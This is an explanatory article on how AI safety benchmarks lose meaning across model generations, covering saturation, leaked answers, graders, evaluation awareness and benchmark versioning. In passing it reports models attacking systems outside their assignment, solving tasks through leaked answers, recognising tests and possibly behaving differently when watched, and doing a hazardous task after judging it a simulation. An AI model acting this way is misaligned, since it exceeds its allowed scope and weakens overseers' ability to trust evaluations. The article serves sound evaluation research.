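None of these results establishes whether a model became safer in everyday use. Li and colleagues say that ODCV-Bench can compare models on its own kind of scenario but cannot estimate how often agents misbehave in real deployments. The scores also depend heavily on which scenarios are included. In two of them, the agent checks experimental results against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A benchmark with more scenarios like the journal one would make every model look worse and could change which generation scored better.

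A very good result on one test may not extend to another. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench. Its successor, Opus 4.8, caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible V³AST-Bench tasks when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Opus 4.8 is not necessarily less safe, because the benchmarks present different dangers and V³AST-Bench gives a model four chances to fail.

Another weakness of fixed attack prompts is that they may have been written to exploit an older model. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found that attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded on it 33.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 6.7% for attacks developed against other Gemma generations.

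A model's overall willingness to answer can change too. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 harmful prompts to four models and their successors and had people rate the answers. Harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, and both successors refused far less often. Fewer refusals may help people with legitimate requests, but this set contained only harmful ones. The raters also changed between the two rounds, from a group of 17 to a group of 12, so part of the difference could come from stricter or more lenient rating.

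People also use a better model differently. Suppose an agent causes harm on 10% of risky tasks and its successor on 5%. If customers trust the successor with 400 such tasks a month instead of 100, harmful incidents double from 10 to 20 a month, even though the fixed test would correctly show that the failure rate had halved.

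## Why does an old safety test stop measuring what it once did?

A web page from 1997 has kept its value if people can still read and use it. A safety test from 2023 is meant to give evidence about how a model behaves outside the test, so it may run perfectly on a current model and still be much less useful than it was. Benchmark drift is a change in what a benchmark's score measures while its name stays the same. It can happen even if nobody edits a prompt, and it is the main reason the comparison with HTML5 fails.

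### When nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. The remaining differences can still matter. A model that safely handles 99.5% of risky requests fails half as often as one that safely handles 99.0%. Over ten million such requests, the safer model would give 50,000 fewer harmful answers.

Detecting that difference takes a very large test. Suppose each model gets its own sample of n prompts, and the tester wants an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two safe rates, the standard formula gives

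n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

On a test of 500 prompts, the first model would fail about five and the second two or three, which is too few to tell them apart. The same formula shows how quickly the problem grows as models improve. In every row below, one model fails half as often as the other:

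| Failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. In the most favourable case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough for the paired test that OpenAI uses. That is still more than most safety tests contain.

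Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 text benchmarks, most of them general tests of ability, were saturated, older ones more often. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap that chance could produce. The exact share depends on how they estimated chance. They treated a test of 10,000 questions as though it had only 100, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

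They also found that keeping a test's questions private did little to delay saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. But it fits the simple explanation that many tests saturate because models really have learned to do the tasks.

Reaching the maximum score is a bigger problem on a test of dangerous abilities than on a test of refusals. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. No later model can score higher, however much better it is at hacking. A perfect score on a refusal test at least means that failures on those prompts are rare.

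Ordinary web pages don't have this problem. A page that displays correctly in every browser serves its purpose, because nobody needs it to rank the browsers.

### Leaked answers and training on the test

Developers train models on web text, which can include published tests and discussions of them. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, or refuse a well-known jailbreak but comply with a new one. A developer that deletes exact copies of the test prompts from its training data may still leave translations, paraphrases or other prompts generated by the same software as the originals, which can have the same effect.

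A model with web access can also find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online. After publishing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic improved its checks for leaks and found 11 more questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way. The company blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight of them right, so marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score too much. The corrected score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

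Developers sometimes deliberately train on the quality a test measures. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score then fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. That drop alone could mean that the model flattered users less or that it had learned to avoid what the scorer penalized. The first explanation is much more believable because OpenAI also sampled real conversations in early trials, where sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

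A model can be trained and tested on prompt injections from the same attacker. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red's attacks in the internal test on which Astra scored 99.79%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, tried 1,810 attacks selected from its own contests. It estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time. At the internal test's failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan picked its attacks for their strength, so training on GPT-Red may explain none of the gap. Still, the internal score was a poor guide to how Astra would do against other attackers.

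As a precaution, OpenAI draws half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test from an attacker that it did not use in training. After a security incident involving its agents, it also built a test that tempts a model to attack a system outside its assignment. It did not create matching training exercises, although it does penalise cheating in other tasks during training. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

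The UK AI Security Institute then tested Astra in a different simulation, in which a hard hacking exercise appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's perfect result on OpenAI's test had not carried over to a closely related situation, even though OpenAI had avoided training on the test.

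### Prompts that an earlier model failed

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test has a second weakness, which the company points out in the Astra card. The attackers that wrote the prompts had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore calls lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected", and those scores do not represent how the models perform in ordinary use.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. A tester writes 1,000 candidate prompts, runs model A on all of them, and builds the test from the 100 that A fails. Models B and C are released later.

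| | Safe answers to all 1,000 candidates | Safe answers to the 100 prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| Model B | 900 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Model C | 850 (85%) | 40 (40%) |

Models A and B are equally safe on the full set, but B appears 60 points better on the test because it has different weak spots. Model C is less safe than A but still appears 40 points better. If the tester had selected the prompts that B failed, B would have scored zero and A would have appeared better.

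Even model A can seem to improve without changing. Its answers vary from one run to the next, and some of its 100 failures happened by chance. If it fails only half of those prompts on a second attempt, its score rises from 0% to 50%.

Testing with an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training doesn't remove this bias, because that attacker also targeted past GPT models. Mitra's attacks on Gemma 3 illustrate the same problem, since they worked far better than attacks developed against related models. A milder version affects OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users of earlier models flagged. One measure is whether the new model repeats the exact error the user flagged, so a model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would do well on it. OpenAI also checks whether the new answer contains any error, which is a fairer comparison.

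The bias mainly affects the models the tester used to select the prompts. A test built from A's failures is unfair to A, but it may still compare B with C reasonably well, since neither was used to select the prompts. In the example, it ranks B and C correctly but exaggerates the difference between them.

The web has a rough equivalent. Anyone who compared Internet Explorer 6 and 7 on sites designed around version 6's faults would have concluded that the newer browser was worse.

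### When the right answer changes

For years, developers trained models either to help with a request or to refuse it. OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5, arguing that it suits some subjects badly, especially biology and computer security, where a general explanation may be harmless and detailed instructions dangerous. Its newer method, safe completions, trains the model to be as helpful as it can without producing unsafe content. This training focuses on whether the model's answer is safe rather than whether the user's intentions are good.

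Suppose someone asks how burglars defeat a particular lock. A model trained to refuse will decline. A model trained on safe completions might explain the lock's general weakness and recommend a better one, but leave out the steps for opening it. An answer key that accepts only refusals marks that second answer wrong. With invented results for 100 such prompts, the damage could look like this:

| | Refusals | Safe partial answers | Harmful answers | Score under the old key | Score under the new key |
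|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 92 | 0 | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Newer model | 40 | 56 | 4 | 40% | 96% |

The newer model gives half as many harmful answers, yet under the old key its score collapses by 52 points.

OpenAI's test of disallowed content largely avoided this problem because its grader checks whether an answer is unsafe, so a refusal and a safe partial answer both pass. On the harder Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crimes, and OpenAI attributes the gain to safe completions. A grader that passed only refusals might have recorded the same change as a decline.

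A developer can also widen its definition of misconduct. When OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on its staff's coding work, it tracked 11 categories of misaligned behaviour, up from 6 in earlier cards. A monitor that covers more kinds of misconduct will usually flag more of it. OpenAI avoided a false comparison by running Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 past tasks and applying the same categories to both. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

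An answer key can become outdated, even if the policy stays the same, when a model finds a solution that the key's writers missed. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed. The correct answer, according to the key, was to refuse to change a basic economy ticket, because the airline did not allow changes to those tickets. Opus 4.5 first upgraded the passenger to a better cabin, and the rules then allowed the change.

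HTML5's designers could protect the old meaning of the `<s>` element because people who had written old pages had no reason to want a new one. With safety tests, a developer may have good reasons to change its idea of a good answer. If it kept the old answer key for continuity, it would reward behaviour that it now considers worse.

### A new grader for old answers

If the company that provides an AI grader updates or retires it, the same answers can receive different scores. If a test sent its answers to OpenAI's "chat-latest" for grading, its grader would have changed four times between June and November 2026 without any edit to the test.

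A short formula shows what happens. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, d the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

reported unsafe rate = d × u + f × (1 − u)

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the grader catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the safe ones. The reported unsafe rate is 3.0% + 0.95%, or about 4.0%. If a better grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers, with the same rate of false alarms, the reported rate rises to about 5.5%, and the model appears less safe even though its answers haven't changed.

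The formula also shows how graders contribute to saturation. A perfectly safe model has u = 0, but this grader still marks 1% of its answers unsafe, so no model's expected score can exceed 99%. A difference between 99.0% and 99.5% could come entirely from a slightly different rate of false alarms.

Real graders make mistakes. When OpenAI checked an AI grader of factual accuracy against human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more of the errors correctly. Replacing people with that grader would raise the measured error rate because it would catch more real errors. Even a much smaller change can have a large effect, as in Zhang's experiment, where rewording a grader's instructions nearly tripled one model's harmful rate.

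When a grader is being replaced, testers can limit the loss of comparability by saving the old answers and having both graders mark them while the old grader is still available. If testers keep only the scores, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the grader or the models.

HTML's closest equivalent to a grader is a conformance checker. A page that used `vspace` could pass an HTML 4 checker and fail an HTML5 one. Its readers would notice no difference, because browsers still supported the attribute. With a safety test, however, the public often sees only the grader's verdict.

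### The same question in other words

An old test usually has one wording for each question. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, studied how much the wording matters. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, and had an AI model reword them. Some versions were more polite or added a character such as a chef or a detective. Others reordered the text or broke the problem into smaller questions. A second AI model discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, leaving about 20 per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered every version, and a third AI model marked the answers.

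Rewording made some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. In all 12 cases where a model had scored above 60% on the original wording, more problems went from right to wrong under at least one rewording than went from wrong to right. The 12 cases below 60% split evenly.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a strong model has more right answers to lose. Rewriting problems in mathematical symbols, for instance, turned 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right, averaged over all the models and benchmarks. If those rates applied equally to a model that scored 90% and one that scored 40%, the first would fall to about 69% and the second would rise to about 42%. The gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 27. Newer models are usually stronger, so a tester who rewords an old test, perhaps because it has leaked, could make progress between generations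 look smaller.

Thakur and colleagues also report a much more dramatic figure, an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between a model's best case and its worst case. The best case counts a problem as solved if the model gets any version right, and the worst case only if it gets every version right. Neither is the score a model would get on a test with one wording per problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would get all 21 right for only 34% of problems and at least one right for practically all of them. The gap would be 66 points even though no wording is harder than any other.

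The results for single kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Models lost 48.9% of their right answers when a problem was broken into smaller questions, and 11.7% when only blank space was added. The changes that did the most damage were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs, so these differences are unlikely to be noise.

The researchers in this study also replaced the models that checked the rewordings and marked the answers. The average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, but the ranking of the models from most to least fragile was almost identical. A new grader may therefore preserve the order of the models even when it shifts all their scores. However, no human checked the markings, and the benchmarks did not include safety tests, so the size of the effect on refusals could be quite different.

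HTML is far more forgiving about form. Browsers treat `<B>` and `<b>` as the same tag and normally display several spaces between two words as one. Where the form does matter, the parsing rules specify how, so every browser should respond the same way.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A test is meant to sample a model's ordinary behaviour. If a newer model recognises a test that its predecessor did not, the same prompt may sample the old model's ordinary behaviour but the new model's behaviour under observation.

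Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This rate has mostly risen in recent models. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76%. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs on its own tests, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

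Mowshowitz reports, citing the system card, that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again showed more signs of awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

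Counting how often a model says it may be in a test can miss awareness it doesn't state. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than Opus 4.5, an apparent improvement, but Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's warning that other analyses suggested the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic again reported significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always state. Measures of awareness can also conflict. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model expressed awareness more often than other recent Claude models, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite.

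Researchers can search a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a simple classifier trained on the internal signals of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it.

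Evaluation awareness is itself hard to compare between generations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, measures how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. The researchers found that the tested models' ranking could change depending on which model had produced the real-use records. A question that drew out one model's awareness well could also work little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concluded that there are several kinds of awareness and that safety claims should specify which kind the tester measured.

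It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that give instructions to robots, found no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. That difference may not be an effect of awareness, because the runs that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one run, the model wrote that the situation was probably a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous task anyway.

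If awareness did cause the whole difference, a newer model could score as safer only because it suspected tests more often. A model that suspected a test in 10% of runs would act unsafely in 37.5% of runs overall (0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 39%). A successor that suspected a test in half its runs would act unsafely in 31.5%. The unsafe rate would fall by six points even though both models behaved identically whenever they believed the situation was real.

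OpenAI made a partial check of this kind. In the coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received 57% fewer. The improvement therefore isn't explained by models saying they were being tested, although they may have recognized tests without saying so, and that could still explain it.

Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. A model might attack a target only because it has correctly worked out that the target is fake. However, the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions, so a model that believes its target is fake may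 still do real harm.

A browser parses a test page and a shop's home page by the same rules. The one large exception is quirks mode, and anyone can look up what triggers it.

### What an old test can still catch

Old tests can still reveal a relapse long after they have stopped measuring progress. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had tested earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, with a set of requests that a model should refuse. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, those models still refused the requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did.

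SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. The public release followed on November 17. The filters had blocked the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault. A harder new test might have missed it too, since there would have been no earlier result to compare it with.

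How far an old test keeps this value depends on why it has drifted:

| Cause of drift | What a sharp fall in the score means |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Probably a real relapse. About 100 prompts per model are enough to detect a fall from 99% to 90% |
| Leaks or training on the test | Probably a real relapse, and a surprising one, since the model had a chance to learn the answers |
| Selection against an earlier model | Probably a real relapse, if neither of the models in the comparison helped to select the prompts |
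| Changed policy | Nothing until someone marks both models' answers under the same policy |
| Replaced grader | Nothing until one grader has marked both models' answers |
| Sensitivity to wording | A real change on that wording, which may not extend to others |
| Awareness of the test | Usually a reason to investigate, but the model may behave better when it believes the situation is real |

Most of these causes make a high score weaker evidence than a sharp fall. If a model has seen the test in training, or recognises that it is a test, a pass shows little about how it would treat an unfamiliar request, though a failure would still be worrying.

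### Building for the old page and training for the old test

Browser makers know old web pages as well as AI developers know old safety tests. Chrome's developers kept part of an old rule about `<input>` tags in menus so that existing pages would keep working. This fully succeeded, because readers only wanted those pages to work.

AI developers know the safety tests, often want good scores, and can train their models for them. Suppose a developer collects every prompt in an old jailbreak test and trains its next model until it refuses them all. The old test will still run and the model will get a perfect score, but that score won't measure how the model responds to the new prompts people write to misuse it. By contrast, a web page does not adapt to the browser that reads it, and a browser maker gains nothing by making a broken page appear to work.

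## Should a safety test be frozen, or repaired and renumbered?

Once a test begins to drift, its maintainers can leave it unchanged, repair it and publish numbered versions, or keep replacing its tasks.

### Three policies

The old scores from a frozen test stay usable, so testers can compare a new model with its predecessors prompt by prompt without running the older models again. SecureBio could recognise the fault in an early GPT-6.2 Astra because it still had its old refusal requests. Freezing also prevents anyone from changing the test, deliberately or not, in a way that favours the newest model.

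The argument for repair is that some of a test's results are wrong, and these errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 tasks are impossible to pass. If a model fails 40 tasks, the impossible ones account for a quarter of its failures. If its successor fails only 12, they account for five-sixths.

Continually replacing a test's tasks protects it against leaks, since a developer can't have trained a model on tasks that didn't exist yet. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives LiveCodeBench and LiveBench as examples of capability tests that continuously add new problems for this reason. In a safety test, new prompts can also reflect what attackers are currently trying.

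New tasks can also help expose leaks in old ones. Suppose model A finished training before an old batch of tasks came out, and model B finished afterwards. A scores 90% on the old batch and 87% on a new one, while B scores 96% and 87%. Judging by A, the new batch seems about 3 points harder, but B fell by 9 points, so the other 6 may come from B having seen the old tasks. Two models are too few to be sure, because a new batch can be harder for one model than for another.

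Freezing a test is harder when it involves agents, because their tasks may depend on websites or software packages that change even if nobody edits the test. Maintainers can store a copy of everything a task needs, but the copy gradually becomes less like the systems people use.

### Why a page needs no version number

HTML moved from numbered editions to the Living Standard, which WHATWG corrects continuously. A web page doesn't need a version number because the browser interprets it again each time someone opens it. After WHATWG corrects a parsing rule and browsers adopt the correction, the next visitor gets the new result without needing to know the old rule.

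A score is more like a screenshot of a web page than the page itself, because it records a single past result. If maintainers correct a grader, a 0.93 in last year's system card stays at 0.93. Unlike most corrections to HTML, which are meant to leave old pages unchanged, most repairs to a test are meant to change somebody's score. Readers therefore need to know which version of the test produced a score.

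Maintainers can change a test every month and still support comparisons if old releases stay available and each score is reported with its release number. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering every release, recording a digital fingerprint of each task, and publishing what changed. They say LiveCodeBench already works this way.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a capability benchmark, not a safety test. It has 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task comes with instructions, a software environment, a known correct solution, a program that checks the result, and limits on time, memory and processors.

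People and AI models had reviewed the tasks before release and looked for ways to cheat. Within months, the project's public trackers still held more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to collect these reports and records of earlier runs, classify the faults and propose repairs, which human maintainers then reviewed. The result was Terminal-Bench 2.1, with changes to 28 tasks. Some had more than one kind of defect:

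| Defect | Tasks affected | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the checking program disagreed | 16 | An agent did what the instructions asked and failed |
| Software, a website or another outside resource changed after release | 12 | The known correct solution stopped working |
| Time, memory or other resources were too tight | 8 | A correct solution ran out of room |

In one task, the checking program required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. The maintainers added the requirement to the instructions.

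The researchers then ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on both versions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, but scores moved by up to about 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy.

Five tasks account for most of the change. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterward. On one, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old checking program had rejected valid solutions. Pass rates fell on ten repaired tasks. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task whose old version gave credit for wrong answers.

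Averaged over all agents and all 89 tasks, the changes in pass rates add up to about 4 points. But adding 4 points to every old score would not produce accurate new ones. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 pairs of scores:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

The line would convert an old score of 60% to about 64.5%, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was more than 7 points too low. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped strong agents more than weak ones.

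Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had already published its own repair, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where the instructions and the checking program didn't match, Z.ai changed the instructions to describe what the program checked. The 2.1 maintainers more often changed the program to accept any correct solution, since telling an agent what the program checks for can give away part of the answer. Both groups repaired real faults but produced tests of different difficulty, so a name like "the corrected Terminal-Bench" would not identify either one.

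### More time for slow agents

Over half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 68% for agents in Claude Code and 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI.

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to as much as 32 times the standard. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. With the longer limit, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The models could complete most of the tasks in either harness but took longer in Terminus-2.

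The 20-point gap is much better evidence of speed than of what the model can do. The standard limit may still be reasonable, because a customer may care how quickly an agent finishes. The test version also affected the ranking. With extended limits, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed.

### From broken tasks to false reassurance

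Safety tests for agents use similar environments and checking programs, so they can have the same faults. Tests that only send a model written prompts rely on less outside software that can fail, but their answer keys and graders can still be faulty.

A broken tool usually makes an agent fail on Terminal-Bench, but errors in a safety test are likely to have the opposite effect. An agent that can't open the file it was supposed to leak may pass, and so may a slow agent that runs out of time before the dangerous step.

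Faults that wrongly pass a model may also stay hidden for longer than faults that wrongly fail it. A developer whose agent fails unfairly has reason to complain, but few people investigate an unexpectedly good safety score. Terminal-Bench's maintainers can rerun a known correct solution to check whether a task still works. Safety testers could also run a script that does the harmful thing, to check that the grader catches it.

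The high rank correlation is only partly reassuring, because it covers agents with a wide range of scores. A safety comparison is often between a model and its immediate successor, whose scores may be close. A repair that mostly preserves the ranking can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

### AILuminate and its versions

MLCommons, an industry association that maintains benchmarks, has published a safety test in numbered versions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented the first. Its successor, AILuminate 1.0, sends chatbots single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons released the next version, 1.1, on February 11, 2025, and the announced change was the addition of French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language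 Capabilities*, 2025).

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between official results from the same version of the test in the same language. Anyone who quotes a grade must give the version number and the date they retrieved the result. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a company must declare that results from a withdrawn version are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Researchers can still publish new results from an old version if they also report results from the newest version.

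This prevents a company from advertising a good grade on an easier, outdated test. It also makes a long public record harder to build, because comparisons between versions aren't allowed. If version 1.1 only added French, an English score from 1.0 would still be valid, but the guidelines would rule out comparing it with an English score from 1.1.

AILuminate's version numbers have become confusing, because a reader with one result labelled 1.0 and another labelled 1.1 can't tell from them whether the English tests differed. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the English and French test as version 1.1. An undated MLCommons overview calls a test with the same two languages version 1.0, and numbers a related jailbreak test separately as 0.5.

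Grades pose a further problem because most of them are relative. Ghosh and colleagues divide a system's percentage of unsafe answers by that of a reference system:

S* = S<sub>system</sub> / S<sub>reference</sub>

A ratio to the reference score of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". The reference is the worse of the scores of the two safest models that have openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is at most 0.1% unsafe answers.

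Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and the reference also scores 2%. The ratio is 1 and the grade is "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.5%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 4 and is graded "Poor", although it has not changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want the standard to rise with it. That suits a buyer choosing among this year's products, but readers need the underlying percentages to compare generations.

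MLCommons has a better arrangement for MLPerf, its tests of how fast computers run AI. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* refer users to a compatibility table, where MLCommons lists the versions whose results people may compare. Old scores therefore aren't all discarded automatically when the version number changes, and companies can't decide for themselves which versions match.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

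OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It contains 500 software repair problems that experts selected from a larger benchmark, with three experts checking each problem. It tests capability, but it also had a role in safety decisions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" autonomy level in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.

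By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty marking. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the checking program looked for a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never gave that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

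Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. That 2.7-point gap left little room to measure progress, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may also contain faults.

The second reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce an original repair or exact details from some of them. Gemini did so for one problem after receiving only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

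Better checking programs could have fixed the first fault, as they did in Terminal-Bench. The leak is the stronger reason for replacing the tasks, because repairing them can't undo a model's training on published answers. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro in the meantime, though it found some signs of leaks there too.

OpenAI's withdrawal did not standardise the benchmark elsewhere. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only 484 of its 500 problems. Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to the surrounding software, or harness, in February 2026. A score on its site and a score in an old system card can therefore share the benchmark's name but come from different tasks and harnesses.

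*Deprecating Benchmarks*, by San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, points out that maintainers have little guidance on when and how to retire a benchmark. It warns that an outdated benchmark can exaggerate what models can do, hide dangerous abilities, or make a developer look more careful about safety than it is.

### A rule for version numbers

The size of a change in version number is a poor guide to how much scores will change. Geekbench (2024) warned that most scores on version 1.1 of Geekbench AI, a test of how fast devices run AI, would be slightly higher than on the earlier version and not strictly compatible with them, although the number suggests a minor update. The step from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 also looks small.

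*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that detects faults in electrical grids, has clearer written rules. It requires a new version whenever maintainers change the labels, the rules for which samples count, the scoring, or the split between training and test data. Adding a new grid or an optional procedure can leave existing results valid.

EvEMTBench applies its versioning rules to each part separately. Version 1.1.0 changed the data split for tests of transfer from one grid to another, so results on those tests got the new number. The ordinary tests did not change, and their results are still labelled 1.0.0. This is possible because EvEMTBench has no overall score. If a safety benchmark averages ten categories, changing one of them changes the average, even though the scores for the other nine remain valid.

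A similar rule for safety tests would depend on whether a change could alter an old model's result, and on what testers would have to repeat:

| Change | What happens to old scores | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation, or a new category with its own score | They remain valid | Same score version |
| A new grader or scoring formula | Testers mark the saved answers again | New version |
| Reworded prompts, repaired tasks, or a new harness or time limit | Testers run the old models again on the affected tasks | New version |
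| Different behaviour under test, or a wholesale replacement of tasks | They remain as history, and the old models take the new test | New name |

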